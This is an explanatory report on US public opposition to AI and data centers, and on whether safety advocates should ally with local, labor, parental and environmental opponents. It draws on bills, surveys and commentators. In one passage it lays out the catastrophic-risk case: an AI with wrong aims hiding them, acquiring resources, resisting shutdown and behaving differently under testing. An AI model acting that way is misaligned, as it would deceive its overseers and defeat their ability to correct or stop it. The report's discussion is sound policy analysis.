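# Public opposition to AI on other grounds, and whether it helps AI safety regulation

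## What the question is and who is involved

Opposition to artificial intelligence in the United States has spread quickly since 2025. Most of it concerns electricity bills, water, noise, jobs, children, and the power of the companies that build the technology. A much smaller group wants to regulate AI because they think the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. People in this group disagree about whether the larger opposition helps them and what, if anything, they should do with it.

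Two people might sign the same petition for a halt to new data centers for different reasons. One could be a retired electrician in a Michigan township who expects his power bill to go up because of a data center that a technology company wants to build nearby. The other could be a computer scientist in Montreal who thinks that AI companies are getting close to systems nobody can control.

The pair is made up, but both have real counterparts. In September 2025 hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, that ran past two in the morning, and more than a hundred of them spoke against a billion-dollar data center, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months later David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told protesters outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic that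 humanity had "sleepwalked closer and closer to suicide".

Four days after that protest, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that both the electrician and the scientist could support. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet all of a list of conditions and expressly lifts the halt. The laws must include the electrician's remedies, which are to prevent new data centers from raising consumers' bills and to give affected communities the power to approve or reject them. They must also include the scientist's remedy, which is for the federal government to review and approve AI products before release to make sure that they do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Other conditions cover job losses, the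 climate, subsidies and union labor.

That last provision keeps the two signers allied, and without it they are easily divided. If the developer pays for its own power plant, the electrician has no reason left to object, but the scientist has gained nothing, because the same chips will run the same models. Only the electrician is better off, too, if the developer moves the project elsewhere, as one did when it withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north. If Congress instead requires outside testing and government approval for the most capable models, the scientist might well drop the demand for a halt, but the electrician would still get the higher bill. Allies like these have divergent motives. They back the same measure for different reasons and may stop agreeing when circumstances or proposals change.

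The bill's two sponsors already differ a little. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, lists "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. Three months later, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, used "long-term economic and social stability" in the matching sentence. Press releases are weak evidence, and both quote Ocasio-Cortez on the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. But when Axios asked about Sanders's idea of halting the technology itself for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), her chief of staff pointed to her leadership of the House moratorium bill and otherwise declined to comment.

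### Models, data centers and safety rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies create one through training, in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers, often for months, until it performs well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time a user asks a chatbot a question or gives it a task. A data center is a site that houses the servers for this work, along with their power supply and cooling. Training needs a data center because the chips must constantly exchange results, and inference needs one because millions of people use the models at once.

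Sanders's bill covers any site for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, and also sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A neighbor has little reason to care whether a site trains models or runs them, but it matters a good deal to the scientist, because training produces more capable models. Whether building fewer data centers would delay or weaken frontier models is a difficult empirical question.

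AI safety regulation means rules that aim to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. The bills that Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, lists as pending in Congress give a fair idea of the range:

- The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could halt the deployment of higher-risk models. The bill would also override certain state laws, an effect known as preemption.
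- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build a means of shutdown into their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or termination.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, another Sanders bill, would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safeguards.

Kyler is an example of the overlap between the two camps. He writes for the Center for a Sustainable Coast, an environmental group, and came to these bills through his concern about data centers.

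Different camps use the word "safety" for different things. Gage notes in *AI Factions*, a guide to six camps in AI politics, that it can mean extinction risk, bias and discrimination, or the protection of children, and that technology investors on the right see it as a disguise for rules that favor incumbent firms. In this report, "safety" means only protection from catastrophe. "Safety advocates" are people who seek AI regulation chiefly because they fear catastrophe, and "non-safety opposition" is opposition to AI or its infrastructure on any other ground.

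The case for catastrophic risk runs roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outdo people at nearly all mental work. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what aims the training has produced. A system with the wrong aims and enough ability would have reason to hide those aims, acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off, and beyond some level of ability people could not stop it. Tests are less reliable if a system can tell it is being tested, and a company that pauses to investigate falls behind its competitors. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and people who accept the argument differ widely on the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whom Sanders quotes in his bill, puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.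 Others say that such warnings hype the industry and that society should focus on harms on a human scale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presents this reply alongside the senator's own view.

### The other opponents and their demands

Local residents mostly oppose particular data centers. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, count more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing about 1,500 planned data centers. They describe these as separate fights that look like one movement only from a distance. Still, residents raise similar complaints about bills, water, noise, land and tax breaks. Mickle (2026) reports in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, sued after learning that a data center 300 yards from their home would use more than four million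 gallons of water a day. They also funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it.

Residents ask officials to refuse a permit, ban data centers locally and permanently, or impose a data center moratorium, which is a temporary legal halt to permitting or building large data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a moratorium as a pause in which to write fuller protections, so at least some of its supporters would presumably accept a data center on stricter terms. Other opponents would not. In Holyoke, Massachusetts, a developer proposed a small facility that on paper would have had no major effect on energy prices or the local environment, and the city banned data centers anyway. According to NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026), one speaker at a council meeting there objected that the technology powers "the things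 in society that are breaking us apart". Some local opposition, then, is opposition to AI itself. In October 2026, OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank responded to these obstacles by forming a lobbying group. Its first job, according to Cawley (2026) in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, is to stop states from blocking AI data centers.

Unions fear that employers will use AI to replace workers, watch them and worsen their working conditions. They have fought mainly through contracts. After strikes in 2023, Hollywood actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and screenwriters won a rule that studios may not replace them with generative AI. Time's *The People vs. AI* (2026) recounts how nurses at 17 facilities of the HCA hospital chain won a say in how their employers introduce new technology. Unions have no agreed demand beyond the contracts. Brian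 Merchant, a journalist who covers labor and technology, told Understanding AI that he doubted the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, could clearly state their own goals for AI policy. Gage writes that the building trades want the construction jobs and resist talk of a moratorium.

Artists object that companies trained models on their work without asking or paying, and that the output now competes with them. Their unions demand consent and compensation, and the actors' union also endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After Jack Gardner, a rock bassist in Boise, Idaho, discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music, he and his wife Cathryn founded a local chapter of PauseAI. This nonprofit seeks to halt AI development altogether, which is about as far-reaching an aim as any safety advocate proposes. The Gardners'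 grievance was copyright, but they now collect signatures for a petition to slow AI.

Parents and child-safety groups say chatbots expose teenagers to inappropriate content, make them dependent and, in the worst cases, have been involved in suicides. Maria and Matthew Raine sued OpenAI after the death of their son Adam, who had sought guidance from ChatGPT. OpenAI argued in its legal filings that he had misused the product. These groups want companies to be legally accountable, and several want both a duty of care toward young users and mandatory age checks. Digital rights organizations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation agree on accountability but oppose the age checks, which they regard as an identity checkpoint for the internet.

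Environmental groups object to data centers' gas-fired power, air pollution and strain on water supplies. In December 2025, more than 200 organizations led by Food & Water Watch asked Congress for a federal moratorium on new data centers, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In October 2026, 185 groups opposed a permitting bill that they said would weaken environmental safeguards to benefit data centers, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). Safety demands have begun to appear alongside the environmental ones. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams op-ed from a partner organization of Food & Water Watch, urges Democrats to support a ban on superintelligence as well as the moratorium.

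Critics of corporate power care most about who owns and controls AI. They ask for antitrust action, subpoenas and, in some cases, public ownership. For example, the author Gil Durán, in Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, wants to take AI out of the private sector. Some of the sharpest skeptics of catastrophic risk are in this camp. Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about existential danger had alienated some people on the labor left. Many of them think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, while safety advocates are alarmed because they believe the progress is rapid.

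Religious conservatives talk about human dignity and damaged relationships. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, took up the subject after an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage, and he asks for "common-sense regulation". The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, has published the argument that communities are heavily burdened by decisions other people make, often before residents know of a project. Populist conservatives criticize Silicon Valley and the Trump administration for protecting it. They want liability for harm to children, and they want states to stay free to regulate AI. Steve Bannon and his colleague Joe Allen lobbied Republican senators in 2025 against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reports that Humans First, a group chaired by former Tea Party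 leader Amy Kremer, planned rallies against the "unchecked expansion" of data centers in at least 13 places for July 18, 2026. According to Mickle, the group grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, so it is not wholly independent of safety advocates.

### Three questions that people run together

There are few safety advocates. The largest AI safety protest in American history, where Krueger spoke, drew about 200 people, while a single zoning dispute in Howell Township, population around 8,000, drew hundreds. Until recently, most safety advocates worked through research, government posts and private persuasion, the "inside game" that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes. The non-safety opposition understandably looks attractive to them, but the debate about it mixes three questions that can have different answers.

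The causal question is whether the opposition helps safety advocates even if they do nothing. Residents who block data centers might slow the growth of computing power, and voters angry about electricity bills might elect legislators who also vote for compulsory AI testing. But a blocked project could move to the next county, and the legislators could pass a law on electricity rates and consider AI dealt with.

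Should safety advocates ally with AI's other opponents? If the opposition helps them anyway, an alliance may add little, and it has drawbacks. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that AI threatens human survival, attended a joint protest in Britain in February 2026 and afterward complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support. But an opposition that does nothing for safety by itself might help a lot once someone connects it to safety rules. Guardrails Alliance, a Democratic-aligned political committee, evidently thinks that making this connection takes work. Holzman reports in *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers* that after the November 2026 elections the committee sent every Democratic office in Congress a memorandum on how to "channel anxieties" about data centers and AI.

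Should safety advocates adopt the other opponents' arguments? The two groups can campaign together without repeating each other's claims. For example, almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell raised water use. Understanding AI agrees with those safety advocates who consider this worry greatly exaggerated, because factories and farms use far more water. An advocate who shares this view could support the residents on electricity costs, where the evidence is stronger, and stay silent about water. They could instead correct the residents in public, or use the water argument because it works. Someone who favors the alliance could still consider that last choice dishonest.

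There are three main positions on these questions. Supporters of a broad coalition want safety advocates to build a common movement with AI's other opponents, because they think safety advocates are currently too few to win alone. Supporters of separation, such as the writer Anton Leicht, want the two groups to stay apart, because they expect a mass movement to be captured by other aims and to push misguided proposals. Supporters of agreement on measures only would work with anyone who backs a particular rule, whatever the person's reasons. PauseAI US comes close to this third position, since it welcomes people with any concern about AI if they support its proposals.

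## The case for a broad coalition

Supporters of a broad coalition have two main arguments. One is that the harms come from the same source, so the groups already want much the same thing. The other is about votes, and it could hold even if the groups agreed on little else.

### A shared battle

The argument from a common source predates the current backlash. Gideon Futerman, posting as Deogin (2023), made it in *We are fighting a shared battle* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many safety advocates write. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the dispute at the time was between two groups of specialists. People in "AI ethics" studied the harms of existing systems, such as biased facial recognition, and often dismissed superintelligence as company hype. People in "AI safety" worried about extinction and often thought those harms were minor by comparison.

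Futerman answered that this quarrel made little difference to politics. If today's models are "stochastic parrots", a critics' name for systems that string words together without understanding them, then the companies are handing decisions to stupid machines, and their talk of a glorious future distracts from the damage. Such a machine could even cause a catastrophe if a military connected it to nuclear command. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. In either case, a few firms make the decisions, nobody outside can overrule them, and the remedy is to curb the firms' power.

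From this he derived aims that both groups could share: slowing or stopping research on ever more powerful systems, reducing the hype, and getting the public and governments to scrutinize the companies. He wanted limits on research as well as on products because, even if models are parrots, research brings the companies money and influence that help them push products through later. And if superintelligence is near, a finished system is too dangerous to exist, however strict the rules on its use. His suggested tools include control over computing power, competition law, liability for harmful output and copyright suits.

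Futerman proposed that the AI ethics and safety camps help each other without merging. Technical research and quiet policy work would continue. He thought the ethics camp had understood corporate power better and done more to counter the hype, while safety advocates had possibly sped AI up. Safety advocates could contribute urgency and training methods that had made chatbots behave better. He cited a precedent from his own field, solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. He wrote that smaller and poorer coalitions had held that technology back for at least a decade.

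As a precedent, geoengineering is an easier case than AI, because no company was earning billions from it. The argument also persuades only people who already think the present course of AI is too dangerous. Someone who believes that AI does moderate harm and a great deal of good has no reason to stop the research, whoever controls it.

A bigger difficulty in 2026 is that the potential allies have changed. Futerman's premise still fits job losses, chatbots that harm teenagers and the concentration of corporate power, because AI companies cause these through their decisions about what to build and sell. It fits noise and electricity bills much less well, because utilities and county boards share responsibility for them, and a quieter cooling system or a different electricity rate would fix them without changing the AI models. The case for a coalition with residents who object to noise and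 bills therefore has to rest mostly on votes.

### Votes and salience

Transformer's April 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* brings together the argument about votes, largely in the words of organizers. ("Normies" is slang for ordinary people outside a subculture.) The field preferred influencing insiders to campaigning publicly, partly because it feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the danger but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

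As a result, the field has few people to call on. When a survey two years before the essay asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what the community was getting wrong, insularity was one of their main complaints. Transformer describes the crowd at the San Francisco protest in March as mostly men and nearly all white, and cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Alex McCoy, who headed the left-wing half of Humans First, told the essay's author that left-wing organizers put the people most affected at the center because those people "are going to fight the hardest".

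In its earlier report on the movement, Transformer credited the inside game with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Supporters of a coalition can fairly take this as a warning that rules are vulnerable when no large group of voters will defend them, though it is hard to know whether a bigger movement would have saved either measure.

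Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Legislators respond to how many voters care about an issue and how much they care.
2. Few voters put extinction first among their worries about AI, so safety advocates cannot supply those numbers alone.
3. Some measures, such as outside oversight, liability and slower building, serve several concerns at once.
4. People who join over one concern may come to hold others.

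All four steps are empirical, at least in part, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The claim about legislators is the best supported. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draw on research which found that when an issue's salience (the priority voters give it) is low, elites and institutions decide policy with little regard to the public. They think AI had low salience in 2025. Most people favored strong rules, but in a survey of five countries they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The same gap may exist in Britain, where 89 percent of people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author asks whether intermittent political pressure can last long enough to turn this support into law.

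Data centers show what can happen when voters care more about an issue. In Festus, Missouri, voters threw out every council member up for reelection who had voted for a data center, according to The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats*. The data center is still going ahead for now. The New Republic also counts the defeat of J. Stuart Adams, the longtime president of Utah's state senate, in a Republican primary in June 2026 as part of the blowback. "The politicians are chasing the grassroots," said Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, in Truthout's *At Least 39 Data Center Measures Will Be on the Ballot*. These cases are good evidence that politicians change course when they fear losing their seats. But voters in Festus knew exactly which council members had supported the data center, and a bill on testing AI models doesn't give voters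 as clear a target.

The best evidence for the claim that extinction moves few voters is an experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people in the United States 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last.

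The researchers say in their abstract that existential risk is the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in their breakdown it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method forces a ranking, it can show that other messages work better, but not that warnings about extinction have no effect. In the polls they cite, around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, even if that worry seldom comes first. People in their focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs can rank first in a test like this without leading anyone to take political action.

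Whether a measure serves several concerns depends partly on how it is drafted. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. Anger over these deaths could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge, rightly it seems, that it could also lead to nothing more than age limits on chatbots. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals almost nothing about whether a model would resist shutdown. But both kinds of testing could use an agency with the legal right to examine models before release, staff who know how to do it, and penalties for companies that refuse. Someone has to ask for these broader measures. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would slow data center construction, which helps safety advocates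 only if fewer data centers mean slower progress at the frontier.

The remaining argument is that allies may come to share other concerns. Jamie Elsey and David Moss surveyed about 5,600 American adults for the research group Rethink Priorities between February and April 2025, and reported the results in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025). About half of the respondents rated statements about AI on a scale from -3 to +3. Average agreement was 1.4 for a statement of concern about matters such as bias and privacy, and 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The correlation was weaker, but still present, for a version of the first statement that put present harms ahead of speculative ones. Some people's tendency to agree with any survey statement cannot fully explain this, because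 the people who agreed with these statements tended to reject one in favor of speeding AI up.

Elsey and Moss suspect that the public worries about AI in general, and that the rivalry between ethics and safety exists mostly among specialists. If so, residents and parents should be easier to win as allies than one would expect from the arguments of 2023. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that one worry leads to another. People can also agree with a concern without feeling it strongly. When asked how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society, 56 percent answered "only a little bit" or "not at all". Supporters of a broad coalition need evidence about what people who join a campaign over one issue believe a year later. For now they have individual cases, such as the Gardners in Boise, who came to PauseAI through copyright.

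Supporters of a broad coalition argue that people's existing fears can lead them to worry about losing control of AI. Transformer presents loss of control as the end point of those fears, since a worker who has lost his job to a machine, or a town that a company has ignored, can easily imagine everyone in that position. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public, openly calls the other issues "side roads" to his destination. He wants advocates to seek out parents worried about their children and neighbors worried about data centers, because he thinks those who refuse to do so are making no progress.

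### A movement that forms regardless

Another argument, which doesn't depend on these steps, is that opposition to AI will organize whether safety advocates like it or not, so they can only choose whether to be present when it writes its demands. The founder of a group called Sapiens First writes in *A political movement will save us from extinction* that "the populist movement is happening regardless." The founder adds that a broad coalition has to be uncomfortable, and points out that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Putin. McCoy made a similar argument to Transformer, saying that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape the law.

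As predicted, hundreds of local groups are now fighting data centers. It is harder to establish whether safety advocates change what such a movement asks for. The best evidence that they do is probably the moratorium bill. In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent people warning of extinction from AI, at their institute in Berkeley. Weeks later he announced the bill, which includes a federal review of AI products for dangers to humanity. Sanders might have included the review without the meeting, but residents worried about their power bills seem unlikely to have asked for it.

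Transformer predicts that if safety advocates stay away, others will take their place. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by investors and AI executives, claimed in April to have raised $140 million. The essay also argues that anger without an organized outlet turns to violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction risk. Safety advocates condemned the attack, while strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might have expected.

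The attack does not fit this argument very well. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, so he had already found an organized outlet that forbids violence. The strangers who cheered the attack fit better, since they were angry and apparently had no campaign to channel their anger into. But coalition builders can also feed that anger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced from a podcast in which he had called burning down the labs the right response to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording.

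### Shared opponents and shared goals

The main doubt among supporters of a broad coalition is that people with the same opponent can want different things. For example, Spitfire News reports that an organizer at Humans First cited Senator Marsha Blackburn's national framework for AI as an attempt to hold the industry accountable. Blackburn also sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act, and according to Spitfire News she has strongly hinted that the act's real purpose is to keep children away from information about LGBTQ people. McCoy told a Humans First town hall that he had made "weird bedfellows". A progressive who joined to restrain technology companies might reasonably worry that she was also helping to pass laws she opposes.

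McCoy replies that the allies share more than an opponent. He calls the problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. This is close to Futerman's argument, but it doesn't address whether AI would be safe under different owners. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage to force democratic control over AI, a goal well beyond stopping construction. If the left won that control and Congress took the AI companies into public ownership, the billionaires would lose their power, but engineers would still have no reliable way to check what aims training had given the AI systems.

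Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, told Transformer for its earlier report that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. She was unsure whether AI's critics could ever agree on a goal, and suggested that they meet regularly to look for one. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence, her organization argued that the grievances existed but were scattered, and that somebody had to connect the Hollywood strikes and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition with insiders' warnings about extinction. The article also described people as more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, which now looks wrong, but its point about scattered grievances holds up better.

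The coalition could also end up on one side of American politics. A reader commenting on Transformer's essay, whose examples come mostly from the left, argued that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The founders of Humans First evidently saw this problem. They started it with a left coalition under McCoy and a right coalition under Amy Kremer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

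Andy Masley, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, thinks the data center backlash is at best a chance to get many more people thinking seriously about AI, and unlikely to help safety by itself. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) warns that opposing a data center may feel to some people like the only tangible way to register what they think of AI. Companies may be counting on this, because they can lose a good share of their proposals and still get what they want. A supporter of a broad coalition could take both points as reasons to attend zoning hearings and tell opponents they can demand more than blocking a data center.

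Supporters also answer that the groups need to agree only on what to demand next. They can keep their own names and demands, as PauseAI UK did when it marched with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with present harms. Anton Leicht replies that any law such an alliance produces will leave out extinction risk. Transformer counters that the public already ranks extinction last, so it may not get into a law at all without help from other causes.

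The strength of that answer depends on what safety advocates could win alone. If a few well-informed legislators would pass a strong audit law without public pressure, a coalition with other priorities could stop it from passing. But if those legislators would lose to the industry without that pressure, safety advocates are better off in an alliance, even one that spends most of its effort on electricity bills and chatbots, as long as it does not push through a policy that makes the risk worse.

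## The case for keeping safety advocacy separate

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who blogs about AI politics, thinks safety advocates have more to lose from a broad coalition than its supporters admit. In September 2025, he wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the public already wanted AI regulated and that the field's experts had a high reputation. He expected a popular movement to damage both advantages. At the time, PauseAI's campaigns were growing, and Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a critic in the essay's comments accused him of wanting to keep the public out, he answered that citizens' involvement was important and that he objected only to organizations building it up as a strategy.

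### Fixed demands and changing policy

His main argument begins with uncertainty about which rules would work. The answer depends on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are, how companies divide computing power between training and inference, and which stage of training adds most to a model's abilities. He gives two examples of outdated demands: a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and a rule for models whose training takes more than about 10²⁵ calculations. A movement built around either would soon have been asking for something unworkable, so advocates who want useful laws must be ready to change what they ask for.

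A small group of experts can change its demands. Leicht thinks a large movement would find this much harder, because people join to win a particular thing and judge the movement by whether it succeeds. A new demand can feel like a betrayal and split the group. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one demand. That coalition did not carry over to another cause, and UKIP, the party that had pressed for the referendum, did badly in the following years. Safety advocates have no demand that big. They have mostly asked for things like transparency and whistleblower protection, and he doubts that these can attract mass support.

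Success would also be hard to see, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can track road deaths to see whether they are making progress, which lets them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Some apparent victories could also do harm. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, activists might celebrate, but outsiders would presumably know less about what the models could do.

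Leicht concludes that the movement would stick to outdated demands or drift toward whatever its members already cared about. Many would have joined over jobs, the environment or distrust of technology companies, which are much easier to campaign on than loss of control over AI. The likely result is capture, in which other aims replace those of the movement's founders.

A reader replied under the essay that populist movements often survive a change of demands. The Brexit coalition regrouped less than a decade later behind the same leader, Nigel Farage, to complain that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement to pause AI could likewise keep raising its demands and blame AI's elites for each failure. This seems a better reading of Brexit than Leicht's. But the reader also thought this strengthened Leicht's case, because movements that keep widening their demands don't usually produce good policy.

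Organizers could instead campaign for a principle, such as requiring that someone outside the company be able to examine a model and stop its release, and leave the technical thresholds to an agency. Leicht's answer is that legislators back a measure when they expect voters to reward them for it, and if voters only want AI regulated in some way, an easier and less useful bill will earn the same reward. American gun and environmental groups deal with this problem by grading legislators on the votes the groups care about. That works when members trust the group to choose the votes, and a safety group whose members joined for other reasons would have to earn that trust.

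By 2026, safety advocates seemed to have less say than their allies. In April, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called safety "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. It quoted Leicht's observation that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies, which will put safety advocates at a disadvantage whenever the allies must choose between aims. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, had recently accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Some critics of corporate power would rather not discuss superintelligence at all. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier (2026) urged organizers to focus their campaigns on resisting concentrated wealth and power, and not to answer the companies' election spending with "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence".

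This differs somewhat from the capture Leicht predicted, because safety advocates did not found the opposition to data centers and never controlled its agenda. They are newcomers asking it to include their concerns. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, also conceded that populism might be the only way to get extinction risk considered at all. One of his readers suggested that safety advocates win that inclusion by making trades with the populist left. The reader thought people believe Sanders about extinction partly because he also takes their environmental worries seriously.

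### Organized support and radical allies

Leicht also expects that organizing a movement would discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws that Bannon had lobbied against. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months organizing the populist right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the calls to senators' offices as astroturfing, an organized and funded campaign presented as spontaneous public feeling. PauseAI did campaign against the ban, but he thinks it escaped this charge only because Bannon's effort was much bigger. He adds that senior Trump administration officials already watch where safety groups get their money and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major funders.

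Leicht thinks five thousand activists matter to a senator mainly as a sign of what many other voters feel, and that they are a poor sign if somebody recruited them for the purpose. The objection that a vote counts the same whoever persuaded the voter therefore misreads legislators, in Leicht's view.

Local opponents of data centers have faced a similar accusation, and it doesn't seem to have hurt them much. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that energy commentators have accused national environmental funders of paying for supposedly spontaneous local groups, and that a developer in Utah claimed opponents had come on hired buses. Yet in the first three months of 2026, American towns blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a room built for 80, and the council unanimously blocked a small data center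 less than two weeks after the proposal became public. But council members can recognize their neighbors, while a senator who gets a thousand calls about model testing can't easily tell what prompted them, so Leicht's warning may apply better in Washington. It applies most clearly to groups that can be traced to the safety field, such as Humans First.

Experts could suffer as well. Most people know little about AI safety, so Leicht expects them to judge the whole field by its most visible activists. He also expects the field's opponents to exploit every careless statement. He recalls how the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor, damaged the field's reputation. Research on other movements suggests that a radical wing can help moderates as long as the public can tell the two apart. Leicht doubts the public could do so here, because the same funders would probably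 be paying for both.

That research seems to support a weaker conclusion than Leicht's. It gives funders a reason to keep activists and policy experts separate, with different names and funding, but it doesn't show that activists should not organize. Experts also can't escape the problem just by staying out of protests. PauseAI exists whether or not policy institutes approve of it, and reporters would still have found the Altman suspect's posts on its server. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as the youth organization Encode.

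### Agreement on an unclear word

Leicht's allies want different things and presumably know it. Some writers on LessWrong, another discussion site popular with safety advocates, worry about allies who don't notice that they disagree. They call such a group a "conflationary alliance", a term from Critch (2023), *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*.

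Between 2008 and 2018, Andrew Critch asked about 30 people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Working from memory, he later listed 17 different answers, including the ability to examine one's own thoughts, being awake, and a sense of where one's body is. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80 percent seemed surprised. Yet almost everyone agreed that consciousness was valuable. He called this a conflationary alliance, meaning one held together by a word its members understand differently.

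Such an alliance grows through confusion about its central word, since each additional meaning brings in more people. A precise definition would split it into smaller groups, so for the alliance to last, its members have to avoid defining the word. Critch notes that they may do this deliberately or out of habit. He calls his method "extremely informal", and his interviews are weak evidence about what people in general mean by consciousness. But the mechanism is plausible without them, and he mentions "safety" as another word that might work this way.

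The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez may hide a disagreement among its supporters. It requires AI to be "safe and effective" but, according to Transformer, defines neither word. A mother may take "safe" to mean that a chatbot will not encourage her son to hurt himself, while a computer scientist takes it to mean that a model will not escape human control. They could campaign together for years and discover the difference only when an agency has to write the test. An electrician and a scientist who sign the same petition knowing that they want different things are better off, because they can bargain over those differences.

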